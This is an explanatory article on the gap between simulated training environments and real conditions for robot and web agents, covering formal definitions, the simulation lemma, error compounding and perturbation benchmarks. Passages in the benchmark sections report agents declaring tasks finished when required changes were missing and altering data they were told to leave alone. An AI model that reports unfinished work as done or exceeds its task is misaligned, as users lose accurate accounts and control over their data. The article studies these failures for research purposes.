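# The gap between simulated training environments and real-world conditions for AI agents

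## Why agents are trained in simulation

An AI agent is a computer system that observes an environment and takes actions in it over many steps. Some agents move the joints of a robot, some play video games, and some operate a web browser for a person. Developers often train agents in a simulated environment because practice there is cheaper and safer than in the real setting. A simulated environment is any substitute for the real setting, such as a physics simulator, a game, a copy of a website, or a learned model that imitates a computer's responses. The substitute never matches the real setting exactly, so an agent that masters the simulation can do much worse in the real setting.

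### Booking a table, step by step

*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests computer-use agents, which operate software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It consists of a Linux desktop with 17 imitation web applications. One of them, TableFind, is a restaurant site with 4,128 reservation slots over 31 dates, where an agent can try to book its user a table for two on Friday evening.

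The agent's *environment* consists of the desktop, the browser, the restaurant site and the database behind it. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, which here is a 1280 by 800 pixel screenshot and a record of its own earlier actions. It then returns an *action*, such as a click at one spot, a typed word or a scroll. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. In current agents the policy is usually a neural network that outputs a set of probabilities, from which the agent draws its action. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the opening screen until the agent reports success or failure or runs out of steps.

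A *reward* is the number a designer uses to score what happened. For the table booking, the designer could award 1 if the database shows a booking for the right restaurant, day and party size, and 0 otherwise. The program or model that makes this judgement is the *verifier*. Jang and colleagues grade more finely. Each of their tasks has 3 to 13 criteria, and a language model checks every criterion against the full record of the episode. They use the scores to compare agents, not to train them, but a training set-up needs the same parts.

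*Reinforcement learning* (RL) improves a policy by trial and error. The training program runs the policy through many episodes and adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Because no one shows the agent which actions to take, an untrained policy may almost never reach a single reward at the end of a long episode, which makes that reward hard to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way. For example, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how the AI company OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. OpenAI rewarded every reduction in the remaining angle, added 5 points for each orientation reached, and subtracted 20 for dropping the block.

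Researchers usually model this as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of the states the environment can be in, the actions open to the agent, a transition rule, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99, a reward thirty steps away counts for about 74% of its value (0.99^30). An RL algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

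A screenshot, though, can miss part of the environment's state, such as when another customer has taken the last table since the agent's page loaded. A *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP) covers such cases by adding a set of possible observations and a rule that links the hidden state to what the agent receives. The agent then has to infer the state from its history of observations and actions. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe robots this way in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, and note that a POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP when the sensors report the full state without noise. Jang and colleagues also model their desktop as a POMDP. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the MDP to software agents in general, with calls to online services replacing motor commands and timeouts or error messages among the possible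 transitions.

### Four kinds of simulated environment

A physics simulator computes how bodies move and collide in short time steps. In *Dex-One2Many* (2026), a study of robot hands, the simulator takes 120 steps per simulated second, the policy acts on every twelfth step, and an episode ends after 16 seconds, or 160 actions. Many such simulations run in parallel. The simulator's equations simplify the physics, so they leave out some real effects. MuJoCo, the simulator used for OpenAI's robot hand, treats bodies as rigid, so it cannot reproduce the soft rubber of the fingertips or the stretching of the tendons, according to OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018). Wear also changes the friction of the physical hand but not of the simulated one.

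A video game comes with its own rules and score. OpenAI chose Dota 2, in which two teams of five players each defend a base, and trained an agent, OpenAI Five, that beat the world champions in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that one match takes about 20,000 actions and that each team sees only the part of the map near its own units and buildings. Unlike most simulated environments, Dota 2 does not represent a real-world setting, and the agent trains and competes on the same game engine. Berner and colleagues still simplified the game by supporting only 17 of its 117 characters, removing the items that let one player control several units at once, and giving the policy about 16,000 numbers per step instead of the picture on the screen.

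A website copy is an imitation site that researchers host themselves. *WebArena* (2023), a well-established set of such sites, uses open-source software of the kind behind many real websites, filled with data from their real counterparts. It is deliberately cut off from the live web, which removes CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out), unannounced content changes and configuration changes. Later copies imitate particular products. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has MailHub for Gmail and TeamChat for Slack, with the names changed partly to keep agents from going to the real Gmail. The ten sites in *SentinelBench* (2026) are thin clones that assume a single user who has already logged in. On such a site, an agent has no competition for something like the last restaurant table unless the designers script another user.

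A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to an action, and an agent can train against its predictions. A world model for the web takes the current page and a proposed click and generates the next page. In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on more than a million recorded interactions with real websites. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) describes imitating a whole user interface either by generating it as video or by generating code that runs as a clone.

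A model that predicts a web page as text has no booking database behind it, so it guesses what a database would have returned, and gaps in the recordings it learned from carry over into its guesses. Xiao and colleagues dropped steps in which an action produced no visible change, as happens when a page fails to load. They also discarded sites that scored below average on qualities such as accessibility and engineering. A model trained on the remaining data will probably underestimate how often a real click does nothing. *DynaWeb* (2026) also instructs its world model to remove elements that the agent is unlikely to use if the predicted page is too long.

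### Why developers do not train on the real thing

Agents are trained in simulation mainly because reinforcement learning requires so much experience. OpenAI (2019) reported that OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself over ten calendar months. Berner and colleagues count 180 days of actual training in that period, or 250 years of play per day. OpenAI reached this rate by running many games in parallel, each at about half normal speed, because the slower speed let it run slightly more than twice as many games at once.

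The robot hand needed less experience, though still far more than a physical hand could supply. Andrychowicz and colleagues used 384 machines with 16 processor cores each to generate about two years of simulated experience per hour. OpenAI gives the total as about a hundred years, which took 50 hours to collect. Both projects used the same training code, Rapid, which OpenAI had developed for Dota.

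Real trials are slow even for simple tasks. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment that took 65 hours to get a small wheeled robot to navigate without collisions. He adds that something has to put the robot back at its starting place after each trial, batteries run down, and machines break under constant battering. Xiao and colleagues mention that network delays, request limits, and sites that block automated visitors slow agents down on live websites.

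Training on live systems can also cause harm. An untrained policy learns by making mistakes, and some mistakes are hard to undo. A browser agent that practised on a live restaurant site would make bookings that nobody meant to keep, and one that practised on a bank's site would move real money. Realistic practice would also require access to somebody's real accounts, which raises privacy concerns. Jang and colleagues point out that even tests on the live web avoid sites that require a login, although a personal assistant has to use such sites.

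Developers can also reset a simulator and score the results whenever they like. Jang and colleagues restore a saved image of the entire desktop before every task, so that each attempt starts from an identical state. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which tests web agents on ten website copies, fixes the random seed so that the same actions always lead to the same pages and the same verdict. *WebChoreArena* (2025) also uses copies, because product listings and review counts on live sites change too often for reliable scoring.

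A physics simulator stores the exact position of every object. Andrychowicz and colleagues used this kind of information to train a policy for a robot hand. During training, a second network estimated future reward using joint angles and speeds that could not be measured reliably on the physical hand. The policy itself never received those values, so it could still run on the real robot.

Agents can still be trained on real systems. The robot in the 65-hour experiment learned in the real world, and several groups have trained robot hands entirely on physical hardware. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe the resulting behaviours as very limited, which they attribute to slow and expensive trials. The main reasons to use simulation are therefore cost and risk, and they are weaker where real-world practice is cheap, harmless and easy to score.

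### The reality gap

In the 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics bred robot controllers by artificial selection. They scored a population of candidate neural networks and replaced the weaker ones with varied copies of the better ones, over many generations. This method takes a great many trials, so simulators were attractive. But Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 of a "near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones.

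The term "reality gap" goes back to evolutionary robotics and a 1995 paper by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, *Noise and The Reality Gap*, which tested whether controllers evolved in simulation would work on a real robot. They simulated the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, using careful measurements of its sensors and motors. They evolved controllers with no random noise, with the noise they had measured on the real robot, and with double that noise, then loaded the controllers onto the robot. One run for obstacle avoidance simulated about eleven hours of driving in 40 minutes on a workstation.

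Each controller received a score out of 10 for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour. For obstacle avoidance, the average was 6.2 with no noise in the simulator, 8 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double noise. For driving towards a lamp, the averages were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. With five controllers per condition and subjective scoring, these numbers are suggestive at best. The individual failures are more informative. In simulation without noise, one controller circled its arena indefinitely by turning exactly ninety degrees every time. The real robot never made quite the same turn twice, so it drifted off the circuit and hit objects because the controller was blind on one side.

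Writers have used the term "reality gap" in two senses. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) applies it to the drop in performance between the simulator and the real device, while Aljalbout and colleagues use it only for the difference between the two environments, regardless of the policy acting in them. According to *20 Years of Reality Gap*, evolutionary roboticists often regarded simulators as a "temporary evil", yet after more than two decades most of their experiments were still done in simulation.

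Jakobi's explanation of why skills fail to transfer from simulation to reality starts from the fact that a simulation covers only some features of the world, and covers those inaccurately. He considered a controller to have crossed the reality gap if it does its task on the real robot, even if it moves somewhat differently than in simulation. By that standard, an imperfect simulator can be good enough, but it is difficult to know which imperfections matter.

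A separate problem is that skills fail to transfer from one domain to another, such as from a game to a robot, however accurate each simulator is. OpenAI transferred a learning method, but not a skill, when it used its Dota training code without modification to train a robot hand. The hand's policy had a different network design and different settings, and it learned from scratch, using nothing OpenAI Five had learned from playing Dota.

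## Reality gap, performance gap and generalisation gap

The reality gap is a difference between two environments, while the performance gap and the generalisation gap are each a difference between two scores of the same policy. Any of the three can be large while another is zero.

### Definitions

Aljalbout and colleagues divide the reality gap into two main parts, the dynamics gap and the perception gap. They define the performance gap separately:

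```
G_dyn     = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]
G_perc    = E[ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]
G_perf(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |
```

Here s is a state of the environment and a is an action. T_sim(· | s, a) is the simulator's probability distribution over next states after action a in state s, and T_real is the real system's. D is any measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and E is an average over the states and actions that occur in the real environment. The dynamics gap is how much the simulator and the real system differ, on average, in what happens next. The perception gap is the same comparison for the observation model O, which gives the probability of each camera image or screenshot in state s.

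In the third formula, π is the policy and J is its expected total discounted reward. The gap is an absolute value, so it shows how far apart the simulated and real scores are but not which is higher. Liu and colleagues keep the sign and subtract the real score from the simulated one, so a positive gap means the simulation overestimated the robot's performance.

Measuring the generalisation gap requires a collection of environments, which *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes as a *contextual* Markov decision process. A "context", such as a random seed or a list of physical settings, fixes one version of the environment for a whole episode. The gap is the policy's average return on the training contexts minus its average return on the test contexts. In Procgen, a suite of games with automatically generated levels, researchers usually train a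 policy on 200 levels and test it on the full range. The same program generates all the levels, so there is no reality gap, but the policy can still do worse on new ones. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this happens even if the training and test environments come from the same distribution, because a policy can overfit to the limited number of environments it trained on.

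The survey treats sim-to-real transfer as one case of generalisation, with reality as the unseen environment. This is reasonable, but it can easily lead to counting the same loss twice. Suppose a booking agent trains on 200 copies of restaurant sites and succeeds 90% of the time on those, 70% on new copies and 50% on live sites. Its generalisation gap, between the training copies and the new ones, is 20 points. Its performance gap is 40 points if measured from the training copies, but 20 if measured from the new ones. Only the comparison with new copies isolates the loss from moving to the real web. A developer who saw only the 40-point gap might spend money on making the copies more realistic when training on a larger number of them would help as much.

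### Where a small gap misleads

An agent that does nothing has a performance gap of zero, because it books no tables on either the copy or the live site. Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of sim-to-real transfer as minimising this gap, and a robot that never moves would perfectly satisfy a literal reading of that objective. The generalisation gap has the same defect, since a policy that acts at random will probably score equally badly everywhere.

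Chen, Hu and Jin (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, avoid this by defining the sim-to-real gap as the real-world value of the best possible policy minus that of the policy under test. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) uses the same definition. An idle policy then has a large gap wherever a better one exists. However, nobody knows the best achievable score on a live website or a physical robot hand, so this definition is mostly useful in proofs. In experiments, the simple remedy is to report the real-world score next to the gap.

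Policies can also transfer despite a large reality gap. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph et al., 2022) used two kinds of simulation to train policies that steer four-legged robots through buildings. One computed forces and contacts 240 times per second. The other left out the legs and moved the robot's body once per second to where the commanded speed would have taken it. On a real Spot robot in an office lobby, the policy trained in the cruder simulation completed all five test routes, while the policies trained in the detailed simulation completed 20–60%.

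The comparison covers only five routes and mixes two causes. The crude simulation ran so much faster that its policies gathered ten times the experience in less than half the time. Truong and colleagues also found signs that policies trained with detailed physics overfit to it. For a smaller robot, the A1, policies trained with detailed physics in one simulator succeeded in 49.8% of episodes there and in 22.3% in a second simulator, although both used the same physics engine. Spot also comes with its own walking controller, so the policy only had to choose a speed and direction. For that choice, a simulator that doesn't model legs may be quite accurate. The size of the reality gap therefore depends on which states and actions the comparison uses.

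A nearly exact simulator can still produce a large performance gap if its one error affects a step the task depends on. For example, a copy of a booking website might reproduce 999 of 1,000 page changes perfectly but leave out the code that the live site sends by text message before it confirms a booking. Averaged evenly over all page changes, the error is 0.1%, but an agent trained on the copy would fail every booking on the live site. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a bound on the performance gap that accounts for this by averaging the model's error over the states and actions that the policy visits. A policy that only browsed menus would never reach the missing step, so the error would not affect its performance.

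Successful transfer to one real system is also weak evidence that a policy will work on another. Engineers can measure one robot's friction and delays, build them into the simulator and get a policy that works on that robot. But a second robot from the same factory has slightly different joints, and the first robot will wear. In the formulas above, "real" means a single environment, so the performance gap on the first robot can be close to zero while the policy fails on the second. That failure is a generalisation gap between real systems. Truong and colleagues note that even on one robot, it is hard to ensure that measured corrections hold for motions outside the range of the collected data.

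### The simulation lemma

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) addresses how accurate a simulator has to be when it is a model that an agent learns and then plans with. Its *simulation lemma* states that if every reward and transition probability in the model is within on the order of (ε / (N·T·G))² of its true value, then a policy's return in the model is within a chosen error ε of its true return. Here N is the number of states, T the number of steps and G the largest possible return.

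Later authors turned the lemma around, so that it starts from the model's error and bounds the performance gap. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version for an episode of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε_R be the largest error in the reward, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. (Lobel and Parr use ε_T, which is twice δ.) Then:

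```
G_perf(π) ≤ ε_R · H + δ · H(H − 1)/2
```

The first term grows in proportion to H because each step adds at most one reward error. The second grows with the square of H because a longer episode has more steps at which the model can go wrong, and each mistake can spoil more of the remaining rewards. A mistake at the first step can spoil H − 1 later rewards, one at the second step H − 2, and so on, for a total of H(H − 1)/2. With δ at 1% and no reward error, the bound is about 12 out of a possible 50 for a 50-step episode and about 50 out of a possible 100 for a 100-step episode.

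With a discount factor γ, 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this quadratic growth is why some researchers let agents practise in a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time.

Lobel and Parr show that if the lemma's bound holds for every policy, the real score of the best policy in the simulator is at most twice the bound below that of the best policy in reality. A small model error therefore guarantees a good real score, provided that training has found the best policy in the simulator. A small measured gap for a single policy, such as the idle policy, does not guarantee a good real score.

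The bound is a worst case. Lobel and Parr construct an example with two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives none. In one environment, the agent always stays in the rewarding state. In the other, it has a probability δ at each step of moving permanently to the state with no reward. Every error in this example is therefore permanent, in the same direction and as harmful as possible. Real errors are often harmless, partly cancel out or can be repaired.

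The standard bound is loose even for that example, because its proof keeps adding errors after the two environments have diverged. At 300 steps and a δ of 1%, it allows a gap of about 449, although the largest possible return is 300. Lobel and Parr's tighter bound gives about 205.

For physical systems, it also matters whether small deviations grow. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of the lemma for smooth, deterministic systems. It uses the largest factor by which the distance between two nearby states can grow in one step, including the effect of the policy responding differently to each state. If this factor times the discount factor is below 1, the total error remains bounded. A pendulum hanging down settles after a push, so a small error in its simulated friction soon stops mattering, while the same error can topple a pendulum balanced upright.

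### How errors compound over long tasks

Many computer tasks give a single reward at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A wrong turn can then lose the agent only that one reward, so the performance gap is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^H. For H = 50 steps and δ = 1%, this limit is about 39 percentage points.

A small difference in an agent's error rate per step can become a large performance gap over a long task. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is p^50, which is about 61% when p is 99% and about 22% when p is 97%. If an agent gets 99% of steps right on a copy of a website and 97% on the live site, its performance gap over the task is about 39 percentage points.

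Small improvements have equally large effects in the other direction. Under these assumptions, an agent with step accuracy p can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that slight gains in step accuracy can greatly increase the length of tasks a model can finish. With a 50% chance of success, an agent can complete about 23 steps at 97% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

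Real agents depart from this formula. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that agents controlling a body can fail after only a few actions, while web agents remain reliable on tasks of similar length. Mistakes also tend to lead to more mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite an early coding agent based on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks probably explain part of that difference.

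*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that agents fail long tasks more often than a constant error rate predicts because they rarely detect and reverse early errors. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the predicted success rate for a 50-step task, p^50 (where p is the chance of getting each step right), already assumes that no mistake is ever repaired. An agent's error rate has to rise during the task for it to do worse than this prediction.

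### Noticing and undoing mistakes

An agent that can recover from its mistakes is much more likely to complete a long task. If the agent with 97% accuracy per step immediately notices and undoes half of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls from 3% to 1.5%, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 22% to 47%. If it corrects nine mistakes in ten, the chance is 86%.

Mistakes often go unnoticed for a while, and Wang and colleagues model this with three conditions: clean, contaminated and failed. In their illustration, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about 10% of runs last 100 steps without failing. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing contamination, about 60% last that long. Over 50 steps, the same repair rate raises the chance of ending clean from 22%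 to about 73%, even though the agent makes mistakes just as often.

Measured recovery is much weaker than that. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six computer-use agents on MyPCBench, the simulated desktop with the restaurant site. They restored each run to a point at or after the decisive mistake and let the same agent continue. Without a hint, the agents noticed that something was wrong in only 20–38% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the task in 23.7% of cases, GPT 5.5 in 21.7%, and the other four in 0.35% to 12%. These figures understate recovery in general because the sample includes only failed runs and so excludes mistakes the agents fixed themselves.

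Delay made recovery harder. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in 29% of cases when it resumed right after the mistake and in none when it resumed 25 steps later. By then the agent's memory, which held only the latest 20 screenshots, no longer included the one showing the mistake. The agents had trouble finding the mistake as well as noticing it. Recovery rose by up to 20.3 percentage points when an agent was told where the mistake was, nearly three times the gain when it was told only that there was one.

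Agents often fail to use available evidence. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

Agents seem to have some of this ability but not use it. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that agents rarely returned to an earlier state by themselves, but succeeded more than ten times as often when explicitly told to and given a description of the state to restore. Hu and colleagues raised the recovery rate of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, by about ten percentage points by training it on examples of recovery. Further training on successful runs alone left the rate at 0.35%.

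Recovery also depends on whether the environment allows a mistake to be undone. Developers can reset a copy of a website, but they cannot recall a message sent to a real customer. In the three-condition model, suppose that a contaminated run on the live system has a 25% chance per step of failing permanently, instead of 5%. The chance of ending 50 steps clean then falls from 73% to about 47%. The agent still makes and repairs mistakes at the same rates, so the entire 26-point performance gap comes from mistakes becoming permanent more quickly.

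## How simulated and real environments differ

A simulated environment can differ from the real one in its observations, actions, transitions (what happens after an action) and reward. Liu and colleagues sort the failures of software agents into these four channels, which come from the definition of a Markov decision process. Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes of robot failures by engineering field, but their categories fit the same four channels. Perception corresponds to observations, actuation to actions and dynamics to transitions, while differences in reward come under system design.

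The boundary between an action and the transition that follows it is partly a matter of convention. When a click has no effect, one engineer may say that the action failed and another that the page did not respond. A workable rule is to count everything up to the moment a command takes effect as the action and everything after that as the transition.

### Observations

Many robot simulators compute a perfect sensor reading and then add a random error from a bell curve of fixed width. Real errors depend on the scene and often persist from one reading to the next. A depth camera becomes less accurate with distance and loses data along the edges of objects. A policy trained on independent errors can learn to average readings, which doesn't remove persistent errors. Averaging 100 readings shrinks independent errors tenfold, but if a motion sensor has drifted by two degrees, the average will also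 be off by two degrees.

A web agent usually observes a screenshot, the page's code or both, and these change whenever a company redesigns its site. Ishmam and Marino (2026) measured the effect in *TIMEWARP* by building an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs each, from the early web to the present, with the same content and 231 task goals. When an agent based on the model Qwen-3 VL 8B read the page's code, its success rate differed by 7 to 8 percentage points between the best and worst designs. When it used screenshots with labelled page elements, the difference was 18.8 points, from 2.6% to 21.4%. Ishmam and Marino suggest that redesigns change a site's look more than its underlying code.

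Training on a single design made agents worse at handling other designs. Without any training on these sites, the smaller model, Qwen-3 4B, scored 22.0% on the oldest design and 18.8% on the modern one with pop-up advertisements. After training on the oldest design, it scored 23.0% there but did worse on each newer design, down to 9.7% on the modern one, about half its score before training. These are small models with low scores throughout, so stronger agents may lose less.

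The user's request is also part of the observation, and real users often word requests less precisely than the designers of training tasks do. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) describes Calendar Gym, a simulated calendar service with several users, private calendars and more than 25 tools. In one scenario, the agent had to give Alice access to Bob's project calendar. Agents succeeded 89% of the time when the request included the calendar's exact identifier, but only 41% when it described the calendar in ordinary language. With only a description, the agent had to look up Bob's calendars and choose between names such as "bob-development" and "bob-personal". Agents sometimes took the first match without checking it, or invented an identifier.

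The user's language can also affect how well an agent performs. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which, when users wrote in Chinese instead of English, the error rate of tool calls rose from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-5 and from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered a value in Chinese where the software accepted only English.

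### Actions

A simulated motor typically delivers the commanded force immediately and exactly, but a real motor needs time to build up force, and slack in its gears can absorb small movements. Manufacturers also build filters and speed limits into the motor's control software, which customers usually can't access, so engineers cannot easily reproduce them in a simulator.

Delays are especially harmful to fast robots. A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels a metre during a delay of 50 milliseconds, so a policy that learned to turn at the last moment will turn a metre too late. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that such errors can dominate a robot's behaviour even if the simulator models everything else perfectly.

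Software agents often act by calling tools, which are functions such as "create event" that take arguments such as a date. Training environments tend to offer clearly distinct tools, while a company's real systems may include several that do nearly the same thing. Liu and colleagues propose testing how agents handle similar tools by adding decoys, such as a second tool with the same name as the right one but an empty or incorrect description. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, also adds distracting tools.

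Choosing the right tool is often easier than calling it correctly. Of 500 failed tool calls in Calendar Gym, 23% used the wrong tool and 51% used the right tool with the wrong arguments. In another 18%, the agent made correct calls in the wrong order. One common error was requesting the role "admin" when the calendar accepts only "owner". If a simulated calendar accepted both, training would reward this mistake and the agent would repeat it on the real service.

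### Contact and deformation

Physical contact is a main reason simulated and real physics differ. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, compares walking with hammering. The robotics company Figure trained a walking policy in simulation that worked on a real robot without changes. A floor is easy to simulate because, as robotics executive Brian Machado put it, "the floor doesn't do anything." But a hammer can shift in the hand, so the simulator has to get the forces and friction between hand and hammer right.

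A simple grip shows why small errors matter. Friction keeps two surfaces from sliding as long as

```
F_t ≤ μ · F_n
```

where F_n is the force pressing the surfaces together, F_t is the force pulling them sideways and μ is the coefficient of friction. Suppose a robot holds a half-kilogram hammer between two fingers, so that each finger carries about 2.45 newtons of its weight. If μ is 0.8 in the simulator, each finger has to press with at least 3.1 newtons. If the true value is 0.5, each has to press with 4.9. A policy that learned to press with 4 newtons will hold the hammer securely in simulation and drop it in reality. A moderate error in friction thus turns complete success into complete failure, because contact switches abruptly between sticking and slipping.

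Simulators also simplify contact to save computing time. Many model it only at single points, replace detailed shapes with simpler ones, and check for collisions at fixed time steps. At 120 steps per second, the rate in the robot-hand study *Dex-One2Many*, a hammer head moving at 5 metres per second travels about 4 centimetres between checks. A simple simulator may therefore detect the collision only when the head is already inside the nail, and then push the two apart with unrealistic force.

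Objects that bend or flow are harder to simulate than rigid ones. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a rope can bend anywhere along its length, so a simulator has to divide it into many pieces and compute the forces between them. Lee gives a half-full glass of wine and a balloon as further examples, and argues that nobody can yet simulate such objects well enough to train a robot on them. The robot's own limbs also flex under load, and its motors weaken as the battery runs down.

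The contrast between walking and hammering is only a tendency. Simulators poorly represent the debris and patches of different friction found on real ground, and Aljalbout and colleagues list assembly and dexterous handling of objects among the skills that robots have successfully transferred from simulation. Lee's example of bad hammering is a 2017 clip of a simulated hand with an awkward grip. The clip shows that trial and error can produce strange techniques, but not how they would work on a real robot.

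Robot simulators usually represent people as figures that follow fixed paths and react in simple ways. A policy can learn to rely on this, for example by driving straight ahead because simulated pedestrians always step aside.

### Slow pages, pop-ups and other users

Clicking a link or button on a copy of a website normally leads straight to the next page. On a live site, the page may load slowly or only in part, a cookie notice may cover the button, or the site may ask the agent to log in again or prove that it is human.

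*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) added loading failures to existing tests by routing agents' web traffic through a program that could delay pages or replace them with error messages. The agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On WebArena, they completed 12.4% of tasks without added faults, 5.3% with server errors and 3.7% with network errors. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, network errors reduced the success rate from 42% to 2%.

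The agents often gave up when they could have reloaded the page. Telling them to refresh after an error raised success on WebVoyager back to 41%, so the agents there could recover but had not tried to. The same instruction helped much less on WebArena, where success rose only to 7.1%. The software that controls the browser may also matter. Agents using Playwright did notably worse when scripts loaded more than 5 seconds late, while an agent using Selenium coped with delays of up to 30 seconds, although it was also tested on different sites.

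In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran each of 519 tasks on seven website copies twice, once normally and once with a change that a competent user could work around. The changes included login errors, overlays, ignored clicks, slow responses, and conflicts with someone else's edits to the same record. Six agents that read the page as text lost 22.9 percentage points on average. On a subset of 140 tasks, people lost 10.0 points on their first attempt and 5.7 when they immediately repeated the task.

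False confirmations, where the site showed a success message without saving the change, were especially damaging. The six agents failed 70% of these runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, submitted a product return, saw the success message and stopped without checking the order. In 75% of the six agents' failures across all types of alteration, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing. Slow responses and other alterations that mainly required patience did much less harm. False confirmations made up 16% of the altered runs, which is probably far more than on real sites, so a more typical mix would likely produce a smaller average drop in performance.

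For agents that saw only screenshots, most failures (57%) came from getting stuck, usually by repeating the same action without progress. Checking its work will not help such an agent much until it has learned to operate the page.

An agent that makes a mistake it cannot undo on a live system can end up in a situation it never met in training, where every episode starts from a state the developers chose.

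### Reward

A simulated reward can differ from the real goal even if the rest of the simulation is accurate. Designers of robot simulators often calculate the reward from information that only the simulator has, such as the exact collisions between objects. A physical robot cannot measure these, so it cannot use the same reward to plan its movements or keep learning.

The reward for a software agent often depends only on whether it completed the task, not on factors such as fees and waiting time. An agent would then receive the full reward for booking the right table through a paid service when a free one was available.

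A reward can also miss side effects. Yin and colleagues checked whether the agent made the changes each task required and whether it altered data it had to leave alone. In one task, the agent had to mark five unread invoice emails as read without altering any other message. In 18% of the six text-based agents' failed runs, the agent made every required change but also altered something it should not have. A verifier that checked only the required changes would have given these runs full reward.

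Technical faults can also distort the reward. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project that trained a model to paint with code. When the scoring system timed out, the model received a zero, as if it had painted badly. The developer fixed this by excluding those attempts from training.

Liu and colleagues report that, in tests of tool-using agents, changes to the reward consistently cause the largest drops in performance. That ranking depends on what counts as reward. Both they and *AgentRobustBench* include misleading information about tools in this category, because it steers the agent towards a worse choice. But a deployed agent normally receives no reward, and it reads a tool's name and description before it acts, so these are more naturally part of the observation.

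### Which changes hurt web agents most

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six changes on the same 149 tasks, using ten websites built for the purpose. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and scored the share of checkpoints each agent passed. Graduate students passed every checkpoint under all conditions.

| Condition | Agents' average score | Humans' average steps |
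|---|---|---|
| Normal site | 54.3% | 7.0 |
| Page code with decoys and hidden elements | 49.8% | 7.0 |
| Clicks and text entries fail 35% of the time | 46.1% | 10.3 |
| Distorted layout | 45.8% | 7.0 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 9.7 |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31.3% | 7.8 |
| Some buttons need a double click, without notice | 26.2% | 7.7 |

Random failures did limited harm because trying again usually works. A person who repeats each failed action would need about 7/0.65, or 10.8, steps on average, close to the 10.3 that Bai and colleagues measured. Repeating a single click does not help if the button needs a double click. When the page gave no notice of this new rule, GPT-5.2 used an average of 96 of its 100 permitted steps. Agents still lost 23 points when the page stated the rule, so working out the rule was only a small part of the problem. Few real websites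 require double clicks, though, so this experiment is better evidence of how agents cope when a habit stops working than of typical losses on the live web.

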